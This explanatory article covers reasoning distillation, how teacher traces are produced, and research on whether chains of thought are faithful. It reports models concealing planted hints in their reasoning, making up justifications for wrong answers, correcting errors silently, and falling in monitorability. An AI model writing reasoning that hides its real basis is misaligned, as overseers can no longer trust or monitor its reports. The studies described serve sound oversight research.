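# Reasoning distillation: where the training data comes from and whether students inherit the teacher's reasoning

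## How a student model is trained on a teacher's reasoning

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on the written reasoning of another, the teacher. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Large models answer hard questions more accurately when they first write out intermediate steps, which are called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. The teacher writes traces and answers for a large set of questions, and the student, usually a smaller and cheaper model, trains on them.

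The method costs little, and its students can score far higher than their size would suggest, but it is less clear what they have learned. A trace that reads like a derivation may record how the teacher reached its answer. It may also be a justification the teacher wrote for an answer it already had, or another model's rewriting of text that nobody outside the teacher's developer has seen. A student might learn a way of solving problems from such text, or a manner of writing, or some of both. To tell which, one needs to know first how training uses a trace, and then where each trace came from.

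### From soft labels to written reasoning

The name comes from work on classifiers. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a network's wrong answers carry information. A network that labels a photograph "BMW" gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between them reflects how the network generalises. An ordinary label throws that away. So they trained a small network to match the large network's whole set of probabilities, which they called soft targets. Each probability comes from the network's raw scores $z_i$, its logits:

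$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so small probabilities have more influence on training. In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 errors when trained without soft targets, and 74 when also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The student could also learn most of what a 3 looks like from the soft targets for other digits. Trained without any 3s, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after one correction to its bias against that class.

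Distillation is more complicated for language because the output is a whole sequence. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) tried two methods for machine translation. The first trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at each position in the sentence. The second aimed to match the teacher's distribution over entire sentences, which is far too large to compute. They replaced that distribution with the teacher's single best translation, as found by a search that keeps the most probable partial sentences at each step, and trained the student on that text as though a human had written it. This approximation is crude, since for one language pair the top sentence held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Even so, their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

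Training a student to match the teacher's probabilities is now called soft distillation, and training it on text the teacher has produced is called hard distillation. Most developers practise reasoning distillation as hard distillation, with chains of thought as the text. It was introduced in 2022 because prompting for intermediate steps helped models with tens of billions of parameters but, according to *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022), lowered the accuracy of models with fewer than 10 billion. That paper fine-tuned small T5 models, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on chains of thought from PaLM 540B and GPT-3 175B. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) did something similar with students as small as 0.3 billion parameters.

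*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two practical reasons for using hard distillation instead of soft. Companies that sell access to a model often do not expose its probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not line up. Soft distillation is still used where one company owns both models. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training the smaller Lightning model for a trillion tokens to match the 128 highest-scoring next tokens of a larger model in the same family. The matching loss had a weight of 0.9, and ordinary next-token prediction had a weight of 0.1.

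### The standard pipeline

Most hard distillation of reasoning follows the same steps.

1. The developer collects questions $x_i$ with known answers $y_i$, such as maths problems with a reference answer or programming tasks with tests.
2. The teacher receives each question and writes a trace $\hat r_i$ and an answer $\hat y_i$, often several times over.
3. A correctness filter throws out every example whose answer is wrong.
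4. The student goes through supervised fine-tuning on the rest, which means further training that raises the probability of the given text, token by token.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* writes the filtered dataset as

$$\mathcal{D}_{CoT} = \{(x_i, \hat r_i, \hat y_i) \mid \hat y_i = y_i\}$$

and the condition on the right will matter later.

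*Compress-Distill* (2026), which used the open models Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B as teachers, computed the loss only on the tokens of the reply, so the student was not trained to write questions. According to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026), developers typically cut traces off at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, so longer ones lose their endings.

The loss itself is short. For a question $q$ and a trace of $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the student with parameters $\theta$ incurs

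$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

where $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. (*MI-Distillation* (2026) gives the same objective as a total over all traces, without the division by $n$.) At each position the student receives the question and the teacher's text so far, and the loss depends on how much probability it gave to the token the teacher actually wrote.

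Suppose a trace has four tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 1.386, 0.693 and 0.223, which add up to 2.996 and average about 0.75. The total equals $-\log 0.05$, where 0.05 is the product of the four probabilities and the chance that the student would have written this exact trace on its own. Training lowers the loss by raising that chance. The second token affects the update most because the student gave it the lowest probability, and the fourth affects it very little.

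The formula doesn't measure whether the reasoning is true. If the student gives the same probabilities to a sound inference and an unfounded claim, the loss is the same. The formula also treats a "hmm" or a "wait" the same way as a token the argument depends on.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The usual example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward, mostly for a correct final answer. The company then fine-tuned six smaller models on R1's data and published the details in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

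To follow the scores, here and in later experiments, a reader needs five tests:

- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a number; the year after the name says which exam.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style maths problems, on the whole easier than AIME.
- GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level.
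- HumanEval+ asks for Python functions that match a description and runs them against an enlarged set of tests.
- MBPP+ does the same with short, entry-level Python tasks.

The dataset held 804,745 examples: 395,285 in maths, 211,129 in code, about 20,000 in science and logic, and 177,812 in general tasks such as writing and factual questions. For the reasoning problems, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. When no fixed rule could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier general-purpose model, compared it with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code, and this filtering for style also affects the students.

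The students came from two open model families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Each was trained on the data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over repeated attempts at each question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
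| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

The row for reinforcement learning is evidence that the small models would not have done as well without a teacher. DeepSeek ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scored 25.6 points lower than the distilled version on AIME, but only 2.7 points lower on MATH-500, where there was little room for improvement. The comparison somewhat favors distillation because it leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 GPU-hours to create its fine-tuning data, out of 147,000 for all its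 work on R1 and its predecessor, R1-Zero. A developer who starts with a finished teacher avoids most of that computation.

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o by almost 20 points on AIME but lost to it by 16 on GPQA-Diamond, where more depends on knowing the science. Training on 800,000 examples therefore did not make it generally competent. The table also doesn't show which part of the traces produced the gains, because DeepSeek did not train a comparison student on the same questions and answers with different reasoning.

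Fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces has since become routine, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* lists several public datasets built for it, including OpenThoughts and s1K. Larger laboratories now often use it as only the first stage. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's models for text and images, describes how small students are first fine-tuned on teachers' outputs to give them basic reasoning ability, and then enter a phase in which they generate the outputs themselves.

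### When the student writes and the teacher scores

A known weakness of fine-tuning on a teacher's traces is that the student learns to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. If it makes an early mistake of a kind the teacher never makes, it must continue from text unlike any in its training examples, and errors can then compound over a long trace.

On-policy distillation addresses this by changing whose text the training uses. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) adapted the idea from imitation learning, a field better known for training robots. The student receives a question and writes a full attempt. The teacher then processes that attempt and supplies, for each position, the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. In the simplest version the penalty on a token is

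$$\log p_{\text{student}}(\text{token}) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(\text{token})$$

If the student and the teacher both give a token probability 0.5, the penalty is zero. If the teacher instead gives it 0.05, the penalty is $\log 10$, about 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the penalty is about −0.47, which works as a reward. Averaged over text the student generates, this penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's.

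Fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce every token of a text it is given. On-policy distillation instead scores the student's own attempts token by token. Reinforcement learning also uses the student's own attempts, but it usually gives one score for the whole attempt, which doesn't show where the student went wrong.

*On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the difference with a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but a small Qwen model treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. The scores measure agreement with the teacher given the text so far, so they favour correct reasoning only insofar as the teacher tends to produce it.

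On-policy distillation is also efficient. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) started from an 8-billion-parameter student, already fine-tuned on teacher outputs, that scored 55.0 on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 using 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4 using 1,800. In a comparable set-up, Thinking Machines brought a student to 60% by fine-tuning it on 400,000 traces, then to 70% with about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company did not run the longer fine-tuning, but it extended a trend line to estimate that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million traces to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation would take 9 to 30 times less compute.

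By 2026 the method had spread to many of the best-known open models, often as a way to merge several specialist models into one. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), an overview from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, notes that the teachers are now usually no bigger than the student. They are copies of the same base model, each trained further in one field. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using more than ten such teachers for one student. DeepSeek compared the teacher's and student's probabilities over the entire vocabulary at each position, because scoring only the sampled token made training noisy and often unstable. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) adds a multi-teacher stage after fine-tuning, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* keeps that stage for the larger of its two models.

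On-policy distillation needs the teacher's token probabilities, so most closed models can't serve as teachers. Fresh student attempts may also matter less than the method's name suggests. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared it with a variant that reuses student attempts collected earlier, and found that continually generating new ones was often unnecessary and sometimes harmful, especially when the teacher and student were poorly matched initially.

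### Three questions about where a trace came from

In on-policy distillation, it is always clear which model wrote the text. This can be less clear in fine-tuning on traces, which is still how most students are first trained on a teacher's reasoning. Only the text passes from one model to the other, and it may have a complicated history. It helps to ask which model wrote the trace, whether that model could see the answer, and what happened to the text afterwards.

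DeepSeek describes its distillation dataset openly, but "distilled from R1" is still shorthand for data from at least two models. *DeepSeek-R1* says in one place that the dataset's 800,000 samples came from DeepSeek-R1, but its appendix on data is more exact. The roughly 600,000 reasoning examples came from an intermediate checkpoint, a saved state of the model partway through training. The other 200,000 or so came from the process that had produced DeepSeek-V3's training data, and for some of those tasks DeepSeek prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before the answer.

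A model writes an answer-blind trace when its prompt contains only the question, and an answer-conditioned trace when the prompt also contains the answer and a request for reasoning that leads to it. Answer conditioning yields a usable example from nearly every question, including questions the teacher could not have solved, but the trace may be a rationalisation of the supplied answer. On-policy distillation can use a similar method. According to Hugging Face, Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 with a teacher that was the same model as the student, but with a hint added to its prompt.

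The reasoning text used for training also varies in form. Raw reasoning is what the model wrote while working toward the answer. A summary is a shorter account of that reasoning, and is often all that a provider shows. A rewrite puts the reasoning into other words. *Compress-Distill* had other models shorten the teacher's traces before training, and *TraceForge* (2026) rewrites a teacher's solutions in the style of the student's own model family. A reconstruction is produced without the original reasoning. One such method, Trace Inversion, described in *Stepwise-Querying* (2026), trains a separate model to produce detailed reasoning from the question, the answer and, where available, a summary.

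Rewriting can also happen earlier, in the teacher's own training. The checkpoint that generated those 600,000 examples came from reinforcement learning on a model that DeepSeek had first fine-tuned on a few thousand traces from R1-Zero. Human annotators had rewritten some of these traces in a conversational first person, and a language model had rewritten more in the same style. Nobody reworded the later traces, but their thinking-aloud manner comes partly from that editorial decision. DeepSeek itself warned that the vivid patterns reflect "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and do not indicate human-like intelligence.

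A small dataset in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) shows how a trace's appearance can hide the way it was made. The researchers needed reasoning for 2,674 question-and-answer pairs, so they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and asked for a concise summary of the steps leading there, beginning with "Okay, ". The 2,408 traces they obtained open the way a reasoning model's private working often does, but they are summaries, written with the answer in view, of reasoning that may never have taken place. Readers can tell this only because the paper includes the prompt.

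The correctness filter does not help with any of this, because it checks only whether $\hat y_i = y_i$, not what the trace $\hat r_i$ says or how it was produced. A model that has the answer in its prompt can pass by copying it. *Stepwise-Querying* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that relies on this, using the same filter for answer-blind and answer-conditioned traces. The filter also accepts answer-blind traces that reach the right answer by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random 16 times has a 99% chance of producing at least one trace with the correct answer.

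*TraceForge* reports the most lopsided result, from two students trained on identical answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Their training sets differed only in how a model had synthesised the reasoning traces. One student scored about 59 and 60 on the code benchmarks, and the other scored about 4 and 7. Checking the answers could not have predicted this gap, because they were the same in both sets. Scores as low as 4 and 7 suggest that the weaker traces broke something basic, perhaps the ability to output usable code at all, so the gap probably overstates any difference in reasoning.

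## Tests of whether a teacher's written reasoning reflects how it got its answer

An answer-blind trace can still be a rationalisation. A language model passes the question through dozens of layers of computation before it writes its first word, and on an easy question that may be enough to settle the answer. The model still writes a trace because its training or the prompt calls for one. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a trace coming before the answer doesn't show that it caused the answer.

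In a thought experiment from researchers at Bar-Ilan University, retold in TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale*, someone works on a problem at a whiteboard but loses their memory every ten seconds, and can write down one word before each lapse. The words help them reach the solution, but don't record what they were thinking during each ten seconds. The tokens of a reasoning trace are like the words on the board.

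### What "faithful" means

Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Nobody has an independent record of that process in a large model, so researchers test narrower properties. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the information that decides the answer passes through the trace. If that information can also go directly from the prompt to the answer, the reasoning is unfaithful, and the trace may look convincing without having been necessary.

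Even when the written reasoning determines the answer, it may not reflect the hidden computation that produced it. Suppose a model picks up a suggestion in the prompt, writes a bogus argument for the suggested option, and then follows that argument to its answer. The text determined the answer, but it leaves out the suggestion that led the model to argue that way. Researchers test whether the text determines the answer by cutting or altering it, and they look for omitted influences by planting a hint in the prompt.

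### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a series of example questions whose correct answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often and gave other reasons for choosing it. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), biased prompts of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The test works because the experimenters planted one cause of the answer and can check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

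Those models had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produces long reasoning traces. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from GPQA and MMLU, a test that covers 57 academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time and in R1's 39% of the time, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

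Further reinforcement learning for correct answers made models only modestly more likely to disclose the hints they used before the gains levelled off. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that they often made up justifications for the wrong answer instead.

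### Scoring one question

In an example test, a researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day, with the options (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Saturn and (D) Mars. Jupiter is correct, with a day of just under ten hours, and Saturn's day is a little longer. Without a hint, the model chooses B. The researcher then asks again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.

| Answer with hint | Content of the trace | Score |
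|---|---|---|
| B | Anything | Excluded, because the answer did not change |
| D | Anything | Excluded, because the model did not follow the hint |
| C | Saturn is light and spins fast; no professor | Influenced, not disclosed |
| C | Jupiter seems faster, but the professor is an expert | Influenced, disclosed |
| C | Notes the professor's view, sets it aside, argues for Saturn | Influenced; disclosure depends on the scoring rule |

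The disclosure rate is the number of disclosed cases divided by the number of influenced cases. If the model switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions out of 100, and its traces credit the hint on 30 of those 40, the rate is 30/40, or 75%.

Guessing can distort the result. If a model drops its original answer, B, and picks one of the other three options at random, it will choose the hinted answer, C, a third of the time, and the researcher will wrongly attribute the change to the hint. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a guess is unlikely to match the hint by chance. It also keeps only questions that the model answered correctly without the hint.

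### Results from open reasoning models

*Lie to Me* extended the test to 12 open-weight models from nine families, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young used 300 MMLU questions and the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong option, for 41,832 runs in total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the trace relied on the hint, so a passing mention didn't count.

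| Hint | Content | Influenced cases | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags attached to the question contain the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

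The sixth hint moved the target option to first place. Young left it out of these rates because it added no text to cite in a trace.

The overall disclosure rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the variation. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate is high partly because it mostly followed hints of the types it tended to disclose. Its rate falls to 74.6% when all five types are weighted equally.

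R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model was the May 2025 update of R1, which came out after the earlier experiment. The scoring rule also has a large effect, so these percentages are hard to treat as fixed properties of a teacher. A second method, which accepted certain key phrases as disclosure and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from Claude, because the two methods disagreed over traces like the last one in the planet example. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under one method and seventh under the other, although Young describes the ranking of models as stable across the two.

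The gap between traces and final replies is more useful to someone collecting training data. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of traces referred to the hint, but only 28.6% of the replies that followed them did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A dataset built from replies alone would lose most of these references.

More recent models also leave things out of their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They planted evidence of a user's preferences, such as political views, and asked a question whose answer those preferences might sway. They checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention of the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when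 the evidence came from a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) documents misleading traces even on naturally worded questions with no planted hint, though it describes them as rare and most reasoning as faithful.

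### Cutting and corrupting the trace

Lanham and colleagues instead intervened on the trace itself. They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant eight multiple-choice tests, cut each trace off after every sentence, and asked for an answer each time. If the model gives the same answer with most of the reasoning missing as it does with the full trace, it probably didn't need the missing part. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

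They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, so it had evidently used the altered text. That answer wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

Two further checks tested less obvious explanations for why reasoning helps. Replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy, so the extra tokens alone weren't enough. Paraphrasing the trace made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the model had not hidden useful information in its choice of words.

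Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight tests, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's, probably because the larger model could already answer more of the questions directly.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied task difficulty more closely. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, where it mostly ignored the error without comment. The rate was 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Human annotators found fewer such cases on BIG-Bench Hard than the automatic labels did, but the ranking of the benchmarks stayed the same. Changing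 a number in multi-step arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

Jia and Mu also tested one of R1's students, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It followed the inserted errors 5.1% of the time on grade-school maths, slightly more often than Gemma, but 2.7% of the time on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard, both much less often than Gemma. Jia and Mu attribute a habit of self-checking to reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek only fine-tuned this student on R1's data, without reinforcement learning, so if self-checking explains the results, the student may have learned it from R1's text. The test doesn't establish this, because the altered steps came from the solution that the model writes after its reasoning trace, when it may already have worked out the answer.

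Corruption tests can also mislead. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises the possibility that a model reading a finished trace mainly picks up a line such as "the answer is 12". Corrupting that line would then change the answer even if the model ignored the earlier steps. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) finds that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b often settles on an answer partway through the trace, and that corrupting the text after that point has little effect. This later text often includes passages where the model appears to doubt and recheck its answer, and a student trained on the full trace learns to imitate them too.

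### What an omission leaves open

Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a trace that leaves out a hint may still contain reasoning that mattered. In the planet example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to look harder at Saturn and misremember how fast it rotates. The trace would leave out the professor but accurately show the false belief that led to C. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

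A model can also correct an error without saying so in its trace. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that calculated a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 instead of 13, then used 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning the change. A correctness filter would accept this trace, and the student would train on the wrong calculation along with the right answer.

Cutting or corrupting the written reasoning also can't show what happened inside the model. A model that ignores an inserted error may have a reliable internal method that the original reasoning described accurately. Tracing the model's internal computation gives better evidence, but so far only for small numbers of examples. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites Anthropic's work of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it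 had been given.

### Reasoning the model needs

The best reason to trust some traces is that a model can't easily fake reasoning it needs. If it can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in some form. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It chose maths problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and gave the model clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a sentence and adding 4,002.

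METR measured how much probability the model gave to a clue's answer when it had to respond immediately, and treated the clue as requiring written reasoning if that probability was 1% or less. Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

The models still often failed to acknowledge that they were using a clue. METR illustrates this with an invented trace that includes all of the clue's arithmetic but falsely attributes it to a dream. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get models to follow the clues reliably, which may have made the models more likely to acknowledge using them.

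This protection depends on what the model can do without writing, which is changing. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that newer ones increasingly solve hard problems without detailed written steps. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how useful the model's reasoning is for monitoring. Anthropic describes the reasoning of its Opus 4.8 model as a good reflection of the model's later behaviour. That is reassuring about stated plans, but a model can follow its stated plan without having written down its reasons for it.

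### What reaches the student

Fine-tuning uses only the question and the teacher's text, so the student's loss doesn't include the teacher's internal computation. If a teacher recognises an answer at once and then writes a five-step derivation, the student learns to produce the five steps and gets no direct training in recognising the answer.

A trace that didn't affect the teacher's answer may still help the student, because a smaller model may need steps that the teacher could have skipped. The size comparison by Lanham and colleagues makes this plausible, although they did not train any students. Their results also suggest a drawback of the correctness filter, which favours questions that are easy for the teacher. On those questions, the teacher's trace is least likely to have affected its answer.

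Faithfulness by itself is a poor guide to how useful a trace is for training. A teacher can write a valid proof of an answer it already knew, for example because a developer put it in the prompt, or accurately report that it reached a correct answer by guessing. The proof would probably be better training data, but confirming that would require training students on each kind of trace and comparing the results.

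## Experiments that vary only whether the teacher saw the answer

A correctness filter removes every question that the teacher gets wrong on all attempts, and those are often the questions a student could learn most from. A common fix is answer conditioning, which means showing the teacher the correct answer before it writes its reasoning.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built a training method around this fix. The 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was both teacher and student. It attempted every question in a training set, and a correctness filter kept the traces that ended in the right answer. When it failed a question, it tried again with the right answer marked in its prompt. These answer-conditioned traces were added to the training data with the hint removed. Zelikman and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-J on the combined data and used it to generate the next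 round of traces.

The extra traces seemed to help. After one round, accuracy on two-digit addition rose from under 1% to 32%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the method reached 72.5% with answer-conditioned traces and 68.8% without them. On GSM8K, which has grade-school word problems, it reached 10.7% and 10.1%. But the CommonsenseQA run with answer-conditioned traces also covered more of the training questions, 86.7% compared with 69.7%. GPT-J could have gained from the additional questions while losing something from the kind of reasoning in their traces, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

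### Why prompting with the answer is not a faster filter

If a teacher solves a question one time in fifty without seeing the answer, a developer needs about fifty attempts to get one correct trace. A teacher that has seen the answer may need only one attempt, but it may produce a different kind of trace.

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, give the probability theory that shows otherwise. They mainly treat the case where a trace fixes its answer, for instance because it ends with "The answer is (a)". Let $P(z \mid x)$ be the probability that the teacher writes trace $z$ when it sees only question $x$. Let $c(z)$ be 1 if the trace ends in the correct answer $y$, and 0 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each trace, given that the answer is correct:

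$$P(z \mid x, y) = \frac{P(z \mid x)\, c(z)}{\sum_{z'} P(z' \mid x)\, c(z')}$$

The right-hand side also describes a correctness filter. The teacher samples traces from $P(z \mid x)$, the filter discards those with $c(z) = 0$, and the rest keep their relative proportions. The surviving traces for any one question are therefore exact samples from $P(z \mid x, y)$. For example, if the teacher derives its correct answers ten times as often as it guesses them, the same ratio holds after filtering.

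A teacher with the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution, $Q(z \mid x, y)$, which need not equal $P(z \mid x, y)$. When asked to explain why the answer is 12, the model may produce text that it would rarely write while looking for the answer.

The numbers below are invented to show the difference for one question.

| Kind of trace | Answer-blind | Answer-blind, after filtering | Prompted with the answer |
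|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation of the correct answer | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Early guess that happens to be correct | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Wrong answer | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |

The filtered figures are 0.30 and 0.02, each divided by their sum, 0.32. In the last column every trace is correct, so the filter removes nothing, and the student trains on a mixture that is 45% early guesses.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, use the same rule to argue in favour of showing the answer. They score a trace by $s(z)$, the probability that the model gives the correct answer after writing it, and call the average score $\mu$. They prove that conditioning on the answer raises the average to

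$$\mu + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mu}$$

In the invented example, $s$ is always 0 or 1, so $\mu$ is 0.32, the variance is 0.32 × 0.68, and the new average is 0.32 + 0.68 = 1. The proof is sound, but it concerns $P(z \mid x, y)$, and Lin and colleagues substitute the answer-prompted model for that distribution. A derivation and a lucky guess also get the same score, since both make the correct answer certain.

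Phan and colleagues rely on the answer-prompted model much less. Their method starts with one answer-prompted trace per question and replaces it whenever the model reaches the right answer without seeing it. The method typically beat STaR on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, though the two differ in other ways.

### The matched experiment

The algebra doesn't show whether any of this hurts a student. Lee and colleagues tested that directly in July 2026, with Qwen3-8B as both teacher and student. For each maths problem, they sampled two answer-blind and two answer-conditioned traces from the model and kept the first correct one of each kind. They used only the problems that had both, which left 935 matched pairs.

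They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the answer-blind traces and another on the answer-conditioned ones. Both copies were trained on the same problems with the same settings, and neither copy's training prompts included the answer. This removes the confound in the STaR comparison, where the hints also added new questions.

The scores below are percentages, averaged over three training runs. Minerva is a set of university-level problems in maths and science.

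| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| MATH-500, two hardest levels | 92.6 | 72.5 |
| Minerva | 48.7 | 38.5 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The original student scored 95.2 on MATH-500. Training on its own answer-blind traces therefore barely changed its score, while training on the answer-conditioned traces lowered it by about 16 points. The two AIME exams have only 60 problems in total, so the 27-point gap there amounts to about 16 problems, but the gap was nearly the same size in all three runs.

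### Length, unfinished answers and the wording of the prompt

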